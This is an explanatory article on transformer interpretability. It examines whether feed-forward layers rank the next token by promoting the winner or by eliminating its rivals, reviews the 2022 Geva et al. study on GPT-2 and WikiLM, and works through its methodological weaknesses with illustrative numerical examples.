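# Token promotion and elimination in transformer feed-forward layers

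## How a feed-forward layer changes the scores of tokens

Each feed-forward layer of a transformer language model changes the scores of the words that could come next. Token promotion and token elimination are rival accounts of how these changes put a word in first place: the layers either raise that word's own score or lower the scores of its competitors. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues compared the two accounts in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), using two models that are small by today's standards, and found that promotion was dominant. Later experiments on other models only partly agree with their findings.

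### From text to a prediction

A language model takes a text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model still used in many interpretability experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

The model first turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2). A stack of layers then modifies these vectors, one for each position in the text. Attention layers carry information from earlier positions to later ones, while feed-forward layers work on each position separately. Both kinds of layer add their output to the vector already there. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs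 of all the layers so far. Elhage and colleagues point out that what a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it. Because layers can only add to the stream, a layer deletes a vector by adding its opposite.

After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector x by the output embedding matrix E, which has one row e_w for each token w. The dot product e_w · x is the token's logit, its score before any conversion to a probability. It is high when the two vectors point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposing ones. The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities:

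p(w) = exp(e_w · x) / Σ_u exp(e_u · x)

The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one.

### Reading the residual stream before the end

The residual stream has the same length at every layer, so a researcher can multiply an intermediate vector by the output embedding matrix, as the model does in its last step, and get a score for every token. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist did this with GPT-2 in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, and named the method the logit lens. The scores often make sense. For example, at the end of the fragment "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top candidate at some intermediate layers was "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor". At later layers, it was the correct "oregressive". *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls these scores pseudo-logits, which represent the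 prediction the model would make if no further layer added anything.

The reliability of such a reading depends on the layer. The lens assumes that the residual stream uses the same coordinates in the middle of the model as at the end, and *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes its failure at middle layers as well documented. The tuned lens addresses this by learning a separate correction for each layer. The J-lens, which *MicroLens* (2026) uses, instead estimates how a small change at a given layer affects the end of the model, on average over a sample of web text. Even when a reading is correct, a token that ranks first at layer 10 may lose that rank in later layers, as *PatchLens* (2026) notes, and information that later layers depend on may never appear among the top tokens.

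The same multiplication works on any vector that a layer adds to the residual stream, so researchers can use it to inspect feed-forward layers. They call it vocabulary projection.

### One layer as a sum of sub-updates

A feed-forward layer consists of two matrices with a non-linear function f between them. Without the bias terms, which play no part in the argument,

FFN(x) = f(W_K x) W_V

Each hidden unit of the layer, or neuron, owns one row of each matrix: input weights k_i in the first and an output vector v_i in the second. The layer takes the dot product x · k_i, which is large when the residual stream contains the pattern that k_i matches. It passes this number through f to get a coefficient, m_i = f(x · k_i). Then it multiplies v_i by the coefficient and adds up the results for all neurons:

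FFN(x) = Σ_i f(x · k_i) v_i = Σ_i m_i v_i

This decomposition is exact because it only writes out a matrix product neuron by neuron. Each neuron has a value vector v_i, which is fixed after training, and a coefficient m_i, which changes with the input. Their product m_i v_i is a sub-update, the neuron's contribution to the layer's output.

The word "value" comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), who proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that a feed-forward layer works like a lookup table, in which the input weights are keys that detect patterns in the text and the value vectors hold information about which tokens tend to follow. They studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, later called WikiLM. For 160 randomly chosen keys, they retrieved the 25 passages that produced the highest coefficients, and graduate students found at least one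 recurring pattern for every key. Some value vectors also predict the next token very well. Neuron 881 in layer 15 gives its highest score to "part", and 92% of the fifty passages that activate it most strongly continue with "part", as in "owing in large part". Few neurons match this closely. In the upper layers, the top token of a value vector matched the actual next word of the neuron's single strongest passage in up to 3.5% of cases, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. In layers 1 to 10, the match rate was close to zero. Geva and colleagues suggested that the lower layers may not share the coordinates of the output embedding matrix, the same problem that affects the logit lens.

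### From a sub-update to a logit

Suppose the residual stream is x before the layer and x + FFN(x) after it. The new logit of a token w is its dot product with the new vector, and because a dot product distributes over a sum, it splits into parts:

e_w · (x + Σ_i m_i v_i) = e_w · x + Σ_i m_i (e_w · v_i)

The first term is the old logit. Each neuron then adds m_i (e_w · v_i), its token score for w. The 2022 paper divides this score into two factors. The static score e_w · v_i depends only on the trained weights, so a researcher can rank the whole vocabulary by it without running the model on any text. The coefficient m_i depends on the text and scales the neuron's static scores for all tokens in the vocabulary by the same factor.

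A token score of 1 multiplies the token's exponential in the softmax by about 2.7, and a score of −1 divides it by the same factor. The softmax denominator also changes, so a positive score does not guarantee a higher probability. GPT-2 also rescales the residual stream with layer normalisation, which the derivation leaves out. To test whether this omission matters, Geva and colleagues projected every GPT-2 value vector with and without the normalisation. On average, the two lists of top 30 tokens overlapped by 64.5%, compared with roughly zero for random vectors. This overlap is decent evidence about which tokens a vector favours, but weaker evidence about the exact size of the scores.

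The sign of a token score depends on both factors, and the choice of f determines whether the coefficient can be negative. WikiLM uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so its coefficients are never negative and a value vector always pushes a given token in the same direction. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother function that can output slightly negative values, down to about −0.17. A negative coefficient reverses the value vector's effect, so the tokens at the top of its ranking lose score and those at the bottom gain it. Geva and colleagues found that some of these reversed sub-updates in GPT-2 were among the ten largest in their layer. In the gated layers of newer models such as Llama and Gemma, the coefficient is a product of two terms and can be large with either sign.

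In a made-up example with two neurons and four tokens, the first neuron has a coefficient of 2 and a value vector with high static scores for drinks. The second has a coefficient of −0.1 and a value vector whose highest static score is for "Monday".

| Token | Logit before | Static score, neuron 1 | Added (× 2) | Static score, neuron 2 | Added (× −0.1) | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
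| coffee | 1.0 | 1.2 | +2.4 | 3 | −0.3 | 3.1 |
| tea | 0.9 | 0.8 | +1.6 | −1 | +0.1 | 2.6 |
| nail | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Monday | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −0.4 | 1.6 |

Before the update, "Monday" is the top candidate, with a probability of 54%. Afterwards, "coffee" has 54% and "Monday" has 12%. The second neuron lowers the score of "Monday" by 0.4, but the first neuron raises the score of "coffee" enough to put it first even without that reduction.

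### What real value vectors contain

GPT-2 has a counterpart to the drinks neuron, a value vector printed by Geva and colleagues whose top tokens include "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Another vector they print has "which", "whose", "whom", "where" and "wherein" among its top tokens, and a third has "kg", "percent", "yards", "pounds" and "hours". In a larger GPT-2 with 24 layers, the top ten tokens of neuron 2921 in layer 18 are all forms of "thank" and "apologise". Some lists also include word fragments. The top tokens of neuron 1853 in layer 14 of the same model include "transparency", "disclosure" and "accountability", along with "parency" and "iquette".

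To find out how typical the readable cases are, the 2022 team drew ten value vectors at random from each layer, 120 from a 12-layer GPT-2 and 160 from WikiLM, and gave the top 30 tokens of each vector to graduate students in language processing. The students looked for any pattern in meaning or grammar that at least four of the tokens shared, which took 8.5 minutes per vector. For comparison, they did the same with random vectors and with the complete outputs of feed-forward layers.

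| Share of top tokens that fit a concept | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Single value vectors | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Complete layer outputs | 11.8% | 19.7% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |

The first two rows leave out patterns that consist of stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of") or punctuation. With those included, the figure for complete layer outputs in GPT-2 rises to 46%, above the 37% for value vectors, so much of the contrast depends on the exclusion. The exclusion seems fair, since a list of commas and articles identifies no particular content. The random vectors matter more for judging the result, because people find patterns even in arbitrary lists. In GPT-2, that accounts for 16 of the 36.7 percentage points. Geva and colleagues argue that the annotators also missed real patterns, because they saw tokens without context and some patterns, such as "villages in Europe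 near rivers", required specialist knowledge.

Studies of newer models suggest that many neurons do not represent a single clear concept. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, took 50 random neurons from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and had one annotator judge the passages that activated each most strongly. The annotator found no clear pattern for 36 of them. The annotator also found no clear pattern for 35 of 50 features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that researchers train to split a model's activity into readable parts. The test examined when a neuron is active, not which tokens it scores highest, but it gives little reason to think that neurons are a worse unit of analysis than autoencoder features. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary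 Space*, study the value vectors in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They argue that most neurons mix several concepts, and that neurons with a single concept can be recognised by a projection in which a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest score near zero. They interpret the highest-scoring tokens as those a neuron promotes and the lowest-scoring as those it suppresses.

Telling whether a layer promotes or eliminates tokens requires looking at its sub-updates, but it doesn't require readable neurons, because a token has a score whether or not a person can name the concept behind it. A layer that adds 10 to a token's logit through one neuron and removes 9 through another has the same net effect as a layer that only adds 1. There is plenty of room for this kind of cancellation. In WikiLM, Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in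 a layer, and that in at least about 68% of cases the top token of the layer's output was not the top token of any single neuron.

### Promotion, elimination or a mixture

Geva and colleagues first suggested the elimination hypothesis in passing in their 2020 paper. They compared the top candidate in the residual stream before and after each feed-forward layer and found that it usually stayed the same. When it changed, the new top candidate was rarely the token that the layer's own output ranked highest. Most often it was a third token, a kind of compromise. They conjectured that the layer might "veto" the current top candidate, shifting probability to another candidate near the top of the list.

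A compromise of that kind fits promotion equally well. A layer may add the most to some token that is too far behind to win, and a little less to a close runner-up, which then takes the lead without anything having happened to the old leader. To tell the cases apart one has to know which scores moved, and the decomposition into sub-updates supplies that. In 2022 Geva and colleagues set out three ways in which tokens could reach the top of the distribution:

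- Promotion: sub-updates raise the scores of the tokens that end up on top. In the example above, "coffee" gains 2.1 and overtakes "Monday".
- Elimination: sub-updates lower the scores of the other candidates. "Coffee" would stay at 1.0 and still come first if the layer took 1.5 from "Monday" and left the rest alone.
- A mixture, in which the winner's gains and its rivals' losses both contribute to the change of order.

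## The 2022 test on GPT-2 and WikiLM: tokens that rise and tokens that fall

Geva and colleagues tested the three possibilities by looking at updates that change the top candidate and the scores that individual neurons give to the token that rises or falls. A token should receive large positive scores as it reaches first place if promotion is at work, and negative scores as it loses first place if elimination is.

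### The models and the ten largest sub-updates

Geva and colleagues ran the test on the 16-layer WikiLM and a 24-layer GPT-2, each with 4,096 neurons per feed-forward layer. This GPT-2 was twice as deep as the version whose value vectors the students had read, and using it was practical because the test needed no human annotators. The researchers drew 2,000 random sentences from the validation set of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Neither model had seen the validation set in training.

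The test scored only ten of the 4,096 sub-updates in each layer. These "dominant" sub-updates were the ten with the largest |m_i| · ‖v_i‖, the absolute value of the coefficient times the length of the value vector. Taking the absolute value keeps GPT-2's negative coefficients in the ranking. A large sub-update does not necessarily affect a given token, because even a long vector adds nothing to a token's logit if it is orthogonal to that token's embedding.

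Ten neurons make up 0.24% of a layer. To see how much of the layer's output they account for, Geva and colleagues divided the size of each sub-update by the total size of all of them:

share_i = |m_i| ‖v_i‖ / Σ_j |m_j| ‖v_j‖

The ten dominant sub-updates typically make up about 5% of the total, and more than 10% in some layers, such as layer 1 of GPT-2 and layers 8 to 16 of WikiLM. A dominant sub-update is therefore about twenty times the average size.

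### Saturation events and elimination events

Geva and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of event with a ranking of animals before and after one feed-forward update:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | cow | cat | dog | goat | horse | bear |
| After | dog | cat | goat | horse | cow | bear |

If "dog" is the model's final prediction and keeps first place in every later layer, the update is a saturation event, and "dog" is its reference token, the one whose scores count. The same update can also serve as an elimination event with "cow" as the reference token, since "cow" falls from first place to fifth. "Elimination" refers only to this drop in rank, which can happen even if the token's score doesn't fall.

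The study used only saturation events before the last layer and found 1,184 in WikiLM and 1,579 in GPT-2. For elimination events, it used the update in which the top candidate fell furthest, which gave 1,909 in WikiLM and 1,996 in GPT-2.

The GPT-2 count of 1,579 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. In an appendix, Geva and colleagues report the layer at which the final prediction settles, using 10,000 examples from the same validation set. In GPT-2, 34% of predictions settle only in the last layer, and in WikiLM 15% do. At those rates, 2,000 examples should contain at most about 1,320 earlier saturation events in GPT-2 and 1,700 in WikiLM. Geva and colleagues do not explain why the GPT-2 count is higher than this. Both counts would fit if they were swapped, but a swap is only a guess. The discrepancy matters less because the results are averages over events.

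### The scores

For each event, Geva and colleagues calculated the reference token's score under each of the ten dominant sub-updates. They took the maximum, mean and minimum of the ten scores and averaged each over all events. As a baseline, they did the same with ten random sub-updates from the same layer.

| Model | Sub-updates | Event | Maximum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Dominant | Saturation | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
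| GPT-2 | Dominant | Elimination | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| GPT-2 | Random | Saturation | 0.2 | 0.01 | −0.2 |
| GPT-2 | Random | Elimination | 0.1 | < 0.01 | −0.1 |
| WikiLM | Dominant | Saturation | 1.2 | < 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM | Dominant | Elimination | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |
| WikiLM | Random | Saturation | 0.02 | < 0.01 | −0.02 |
| WikiLM | Random | Elimination | 0.02 | < 0.01 | −0.02 |

Random sub-updates barely change the reference token's score, which makes the dominant ones worth examining. When a token rises to first place, the strongest upward push on its score is larger than the strongest downward push (8.5 against 4.9 in GPT-2, 1.2 against 0.8 in WikiLM). When a token loses first place, the two pushes are almost equal (4.0 and 3.6 in GPT-2, 0.5 and 0.5 in WikiLM) and the mean is close to zero. The downward pushes should be larger if neurons were removing these tokens from the top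 by lowering their scores, so the tokens appear to fall because others overtake them. Geva and colleagues conclude that tokens become top candidates because dominant sub-updates push them up.

The evidence is much stronger for GPT-2 than for WikiLM. Multiplying each mean by ten gives the combined effect of the ten dominant sub-updates. In GPT-2, they add about 13 to the logit of a rising token and about 1 to the logit of a falling token. In WikiLM, they add less than 0.1 to the logit of a rising token and subtract about 0.1 from the logit of a falling token.

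The two models differ in how their sub-updates combine, as well as in scale. In GPT-2, the largest push up and the largest push down together contribute 8.5 − 4.9 = 3.6, so the other eight sub-updates must add 9.4, which means support for the rising token is broad. In WikiLM, the two extremes contribute 0.4, but the total is below 0.1, so the other eight must subtract at least 0.3. The ten nearly cancel out, and the only evidence for promotion is the single largest score.

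### Layer by layer, and the exception at the end

The averages in the table combine events from many layers. In a separate analysis, Geva and colleagues took the top candidate token before each feed-forward update, whether or not it kept its place, and calculated its scores layer by layer. The mean is zero or above through most of both models, and the maximum scores have clear peaks in layers 3 to 5 of GPT-2 and layers 4 to 11 of WikiLM. This counts against the "veto" conjecture of 2020, at least for those layers, because a layer that vetoed the top candidate should give it negative scores on average.

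The pattern changes in layers 23 and 24 of GPT-2 and layers 14 to 16 of WikiLM, where the scores spread out in both directions and some dominant sub-updates strongly push down the top candidate.

To find the neurons responsible, Geva and colleagues grouped each model's value vectors into 10,000 clusters of vectors that point in similar directions. They then collected the sub-updates that changed the top candidate's score by more than 10 in GPT-2 or more than 5 in WikiLM, and counted which clusters these came from. A small set of clusters accounted for these large changes, containing 1.7% of the value vectors in GPT-2 (about 1,700 neurons) and 1.1% in WikiLM (about 700).

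Some of these vectors are in the upper layers and give their highest scores to unlikely tokens, such as rare words. Others occur throughout the model and give their highest scores to common tokens, such as stopwords. Both kinds are active mostly when the input has at most three tokens or the next token is easy to guess, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence. This agrees with Geva and colleagues' 2020 study of WikiLM. In the cases where a layer's top output token matched the top token of at least one neuron, that token was a common stopword 60% of the time, and the input had fewer than five tokens 43% of the time.

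A neuron can favour rare words without making the model predict them. Geva and colleagues suggest that such value vectors act as "saturation vectors", which pass on a finished prediction without changing the top tokens. A sub-update can give the top candidate a large negative score without lowering its rank. Suppose "dog" has a logit of 12, "cat" has 10 and 300 rare words each have −5. A sub-update subtracts 4 from both animals and adds 4 to every rare word. "Dog" still leads "cat" by 2, and the rare words are far behind at −1. The probability of "dog" falls only from 88% to 85%.

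The evidence for this reading is indirect, since it consists of where the vectors are located and when they are active. The paper does not report a direct test, which would switch these neurons off and check whether the prediction stays the same.

Many predictions are still open in the last layers, the ones that depart from the promotion pattern. According to the appendix, 49% of GPT-2's predictions settle only in layers 23 and 24, and 35% of WikiLM's settle in layers 14 to 16. In 2020, Geva and colleagues examined 100 cases in which WikiLM's last feed-forward layer replaced the top candidate with a compromise token. In 66 of them, the new token was unrelated in meaning to the old one, as when "same" replaced "people".

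### A rule for stopping early

Besides an intervention that made GPT-2's text less toxic, Geva and colleagues tried using their findings to save computation. If a prediction has already settled at layer 10, for example, the remaining layers are unnecessary and a program could stop there. But the program would have to recognise this without running those layers, so the researchers tested whether the dominant sub-updates indicate that a prediction has settled.

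The researchers used 10,000 validation examples, 90% to build a rule for stopping the computation early and 10% to test it. For each example and layer, they recorded which clusters the ten dominant sub-updates belonged to, this time using only 200 clusters. They sorted these records by whether the prediction had settled at that layer. At each layer, the rule compares a new example's clusters with both groups of records for that layer, and stops the computation if they overlap more with the settled group.

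| Method | Agreement with the full model | Layers saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rule using dominant sub-updates | 94.1% | 20.0% (3.2 of 16) |
| Classifier on the residual stream | 94.4% | 18.8% (3.0 of 16) |
| Classifier on the layer's output | 92.9% | 19.4% (3.1 of 16) |

The figures are averages over five runs, and the saving counts only examples where the early prediction was correct. Geva and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression classifier for each layer. The small differences between methods mean little, since the classifiers' accuracy varied by around six percentage points between runs. They ran the comparison only on WikiLM, because GPT-2's predictions tend to settle too late for stopping early to save much computation.

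The result shows that the identities of the ten largest sub-updates carry about as much information about saturation as the whole residual stream. This adds little evidence for promotion, because the rule never uses the scores. Neurons that lowered the scores of rival tokens, or that only responded to short or predictable inputs, would be equally good signals.

The saving may not carry over to newer models. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, measured how many layers a model could skip if the similarity between its intermediate and final logits were known in advance. Allowing an accuracy loss of up to 5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they found that Llama 2 7B could skip 4.69% of its layers, Llama 3 8B only 0.18%, Qwen3-8B 0.10% and OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model 7.26%. These figures aren't directly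 comparable with the 20% from 2022, because Wei and colleagues used exam questions instead of Wikipedia sentences and required all the logits to be similar, while the WikiLM rule required only the right top token. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 figures can be compared with each other because they come from the same test.

### Problems with the choice of events

Both definitions select updates by their outcome. A token that has just reached first place must have risen relative to other tokens, so it would tend to have positive scores even if neurons pushed tokens up and down at random. The positive scores in saturation events are therefore weak evidence by themselves. The same bias should produce negative scores in elimination events, but the mean there is close to zero, so the falling tokens are more informative than the rising ones.

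Even so, part of the asymmetry may come from the size of the vocabulary. The falling token is one particular token, while its replacement is the highest-scoring of some 50,000 other tokens in GPT-2 and 268,000 in WikiLM. If all scores changed at random, the replacement would usually be a token with an especially large gain, while the change in the old top token's score would be closer to average. The replacement would still have been promoted, in the sense that its score rose, but that would be little evidence of any special role for feed-forward layers.

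Depth also complicates the comparison between saturation and elimination events. In GPT-2, the maximum score drops from 8.5 in saturation events to 4.0 in elimination events, which Geva and colleagues take as a sign that rising tokens receive a stronger push. But the scores of random sub-updates, which were not chosen for their effect, show a similar drop, from 0.2 to 0.1. This may be because the two kinds of event happen in different layers. Of the GPT-2 predictions that settle before the last layer, about 45% do so in layers 21 to 23, and layer 23 is one of the two with extreme scores. If elimination events tend to come earlier, the comparison is partly between late layers and early ones. A fair test would match the events by layer.

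The study also scores only one token per event. In the animal example, suppose "cow" starts with a logit of 5 and "dog" with 4. An update adds 0.5 to "dog" and takes 2 from "cow", so "dog" wins by 4.5 to 3. Without the fall in "cow", "dog" would have stayed behind. But for the saturation event, the study records only the 0.5 that "dog" gained, which counts towards promotion. It scores "cow" only if this was also the largest fall in that example, and that score goes into a separate average. Seeing which change mattered requires scoring both the old leader and the new one in the same update. The choice of zero point is a further difficulty, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

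Some neurons also suppress rising tokens. In GPT-2, the average minimum score for rising tokens is −4.9, lower than the −3.6 for falling tokens. "Promotion" therefore describes the net effect of the dominant neurons, some of which work strongly against the rising token but are outweighed by others.

That balance covers only the ten largest sub-updates, and the rest may matter more. In GPT-2's saturation events, a random sub-update gives the rising token a mean score of 0.01. At that rate, the 4,086 neurons outside the top ten would add about 41 to the token's logit, three times as much as the dominant ones. This estimate is rough, since rounding alone could put it anywhere from 20 to 60, but it suggests that the layer raises the rising token's logit overall. For falling tokens the table lists only "< 0.01", which is too imprecise to multiply by 4,086, so the layer's total effect on them is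 unknown. Geva and colleagues could have measured the total effect directly by multiplying the complete layer output by the embeddings of the two competing tokens, which takes two dot products per event.

Finally, some of the tokens that fall may never have been real candidates. The 2022 test decodes intermediate layers in the same way as the logit lens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) compared the logit lens with the tuned lens. With the tuned lens, the early top candidates are mostly very common tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model, the ten most frequent tokens supply more than 75% of the top candidates at the first layer but only a third of the final predictions. With the logit lens, most of the early top candidates come from outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens, and Gupta and colleagues think the likely reason is that the lens fails to decode those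 layers. A meaningless top candidate can fall very far in one update, and the 2022 study selected the largest fall. No neuron would need to lower that token's score, so these cases would pull the average for falling tokens towards zero. It is unclear how many of the elimination events are of this kind.

### Saturation in other models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the score comparison on a newer model. Later work more often starts from the result, as *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens to Explain Chain-of-Thought* (2024) does in its study of arithmetic. But *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) shows saturation events in two newer models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the same prompt for both.

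Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, studied saturation events, in which the top token stops changing before the final layer. They used GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, on 60,000 tokens of news text. They extended the definition to lower ranks and found that the top token tends to settle first, then the second-ranked token, and so on. An image classifier and a speech recogniser showed the same tendency. So did a GPT2-XL with random weights, for the first four ranks.

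An untrained network hasn't learned to promote sensible words, yet its top candidate can still stop changing before the last layer. One plausible explanation is that the residual stream grows as layers add to it, so each new addition is small compared with the sum and seldom changes the ranking of tokens. A saturation event therefore doesn't show that the layer where it happens did anything special. Comparing scores between the trained and untrained models would help separate what GPT-2 has learned from the effects of adding vectors, but the 2022 study had no such baseline.

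Lioubashevski and colleagues also tested whether the residual stream encodes saturation. They took two positions in a text with the same final prediction, where the prediction settled at a much earlier layer in one position than in the other. They then copied the residual stream from the early-settling position into the next layer of the late-settling one. When the copy came from the layer where the early prediction had settled, or from a later layer, the late prediction often settled as soon as the copy was inserted. Copies from before that layer almost never had this effect. Lioubashevski and colleagues interpret the change as a switch from choosing the top-ranked token to choosing the second-ranked one. A simpler possible explanation is that one token already has a lead large enough to keep, and copying the residual stream copies that lead too.

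The timing also depends on the part of speech. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, Gupta and colleagues found that when the final prediction is a determiner such as "the", it first becomes the top-ranked token around layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives do so closer to layer 20. If GPT-2 behaves similarly, leaving out the last layer, as the 2022 test did for saturation, removes proportionally more content words.

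Omitting the last layers could be more serious in newer models. Wei and colleagues found that the intermediate logits of Llama 3 8B and the Qwen models stay fairly unlike the final logits through most layers, then quickly become similar near the end, while those of Llama 2 7B converge earlier and more smoothly. Across the released training checkpoints of Pythia-12B, the similarity in the middle layers fell. If much of the final ranking now takes shape in the last layers, a repeat of the test would have to include them. Some direct suppression would probably appear there. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) reports that when a model lists several answers to a question, its feed-forward layers raise the scores of all the answers, and the deeper ones also lower the scores of those it has already given.

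## What a token score does and does not show

The 2022 test relies on the rule that a positive token score raises a token's probability and a negative score lowers it. Geva and colleagues derive this rule by treating the softmax denominator as constant, and *Sharing Matters* (2024), a study of neurons across languages and tasks, repeats the derivation. But the denominator changes whenever a sub-update changes the logits, so a token with a positive score can lose probability if the logits of other tokens rise more.

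### When a positive score raises a probability

Write l_u for the logit of token u before a sub-update, s_u for the score that the sub-update adds to it, and Z for the old denominator, the sum of exp(l_u) over the vocabulary. The new probability of a token w is

p'(w) = exp(l_w + s_w) / Σ_u exp(l_u + s_u)

Each exp(l_u) equals Z · p(u), so Z cancels:

p'(w) / p(w) = exp(s_w) / Σ_u p(u) exp(s_u)

The sum on the right is an average of exp(s_u) in which likely tokens count for more. Token w gains probability only if exp(s_w) is above this average, which means that

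s_w > log Σ_u p(u) exp(s_u)

Take four animals and a sub-update that adds 1 to "cow" and 3 to "dog":

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Score | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow | 2.0 | 46% | +1 | 3.0 | 16% |
| dog | 1.6 | 31% | +3 | 4.6 | 81% |
| cat | 1.0 | 17% | 0 | 1.0 | 2% |
| goat | 0 | 6% | 0 | 0 | 1% |

The average of exp(s_u) is about 7.68, and the threshold is its logarithm, 2.04. The score of "dog" is above the threshold and the score of "cow" is below it, so "cow" loses almost two thirds of its probability despite its positive score.

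The threshold also depends on the text. If "dog" had started with a logit of −3, it would have had little weight in the average, and the same four scores would have raised "cow" from 66% to 81%. A researcher therefore can't infer from the sign of a token's score whether its probability rises or falls, even for a fixed sub-update.

### The same update as promotion or elimination

Subtracting 3 from every score in the table gives "cow" −2, "dog" 0, and "cat" and "goat" −3. The new logits are 0, 1.6, −2 and −3, but the probabilities are still 16%, 81%, 2% and 1%, because subtracting a constant from every logit divides the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor. The original scores look like promotion because no logit falls, while the new ones look like pure elimination because the logit for "dog" is unchanged and every other logit falls.

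In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) make the same objection to the 2022 derivation. They show that adding scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1 to logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4 produces the same distribution as adding scores of 6, 4, 4 and 4. In both cases, the last token's probability drops from 64% to 53%, although its score is positive.

The 2022 results depend on where zero falls on the token-score scale, which a model's predictions don't determine. Adding the same vector c to every row of the output embedding matrix changes every token's logit by the same amount, c · x, so the model's predictions stay the same. But it also changes all of neuron i's token scores by m_i (c · v_i), which can be a different amount for each neuron. Two models with identical predictions could therefore have different signs, means, maximums and minimums in the 2022 table.

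Falling tokens have a mean score of 0.1 in GPT-2, and Geva and colleagues conclude from this near-zero value that they are not pushed down. If a shift of this kind lowered the dominant scores by 1 on average, the mean would be −0.9 for falling tokens and 0.3 for rising ones, and the table would look like evidence of elimination. The gap of 1.2 between the means is more reliable, but it compares different tokens in different updates, and the shift may differ between the two groups. The estimate that the neurons outside the top ten add about 41 to a rising token's logit has the same weakness, since some of that 41 may be added to every token's logit.

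Such offsets occur in practice. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies training runs in which the logits grow out of control, and traces part of the problem to final residual streams that align with the average output embedding. It proposes subtracting that average from every output embedding after each training step, which makes the mean logit zero without changing the differences between logits or the probabilities. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) calls the offset a "common-shift channel". The offset does not affect the usual training loss, but it does affect z-loss, an extra penalty that some developers put on the size of the softmax denominator. The raw level of the scores may therefore reflect the model's training as well as its predictions.

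### Measures that do not depend on the zero point

The simplest alternative is the difference between two tokens' scores, which cancels any shift common to both. "Dog" gains 2 on "cow" in either version of the example, going from 0.4 behind to 1.6 ahead. Differences also add up exactly over neurons and layers, so a researcher can work out how much each sub-update contributed when one token overtakes another.

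A difference in scores can't distinguish promotion from suppression, though. Scores of +2 for "dog" and 0 for "cow" give "dog" the same advantage as scores of 0 and −2. If the vocabulary contained only these two words, both updates would have the same effect on the output probabilities, and there would be no basis for disputing whether the update promoted "dog" or eliminated "cow".

Yu and Ananiadou propose another measure, the increase in the token's log probability. By the formula above, this is the token's score minus the threshold:

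log p'(w) − log p(w) = s_w − log Σ_u p(u) exp(s_u)

The score minus the threshold is 3 − 2.04 = 0.96 for "dog" and 1 − 2.04 = −1.04 for "cow". Adding the same amount to every score raises the threshold by that amount, so these differences stay the same.

They tested the measure on questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months, with 1,350 sentences for the 36-layer GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each sentence they picked ten feed-forward neurons from the whole model, set their parameters to zero and ran the model again. They repeated this with several ways of picking the ten, including ranking neurons by the product of coefficient and vector length, which Geva and colleagues used to find dominant sub-updates.

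| How the ten neurons were picked | Probability of correct token, GPT2-large | Probability of correct token, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Probability of the token from the sub-update alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Coefficient times vector length | 8.1% | 22.6% |

Removing the ten largest sub-updates left the correct answer slightly more likely than before. This may be a problem for the 2022 test, which scored only the largest sub-updates. The two experiments differ in important ways, since Geva and colleagues took ten neurons from every layer and tracked the model's top candidate, which isn't always the correct answer. Still, the result suggests that the size of a neuron's sub-update is a poor indicator of whether the neuron supports a particular token.

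The increase in a token's log probability is a good measure of whether a neuron helps that token. Like the score difference, however, it does not distinguish raising the token's own score from lowering other tokens' scores, since either change raises the token's probability.

### Using the rest of the vocabulary as a reference

What separates the two cases is the tokens that take no part in the contest. Starting from the same four logits, compare a sub-update that adds 2 to "dog" with one that takes 2 from "cow":

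| Token | Before | After adding 2 to "dog" | After taking 2 from "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cow | 46% | 15% | 10% |
| dog | 31% | 77% | 51% |
| cat | 17% | 6% | 28% |
| goat | 6% | 2% | 10% |

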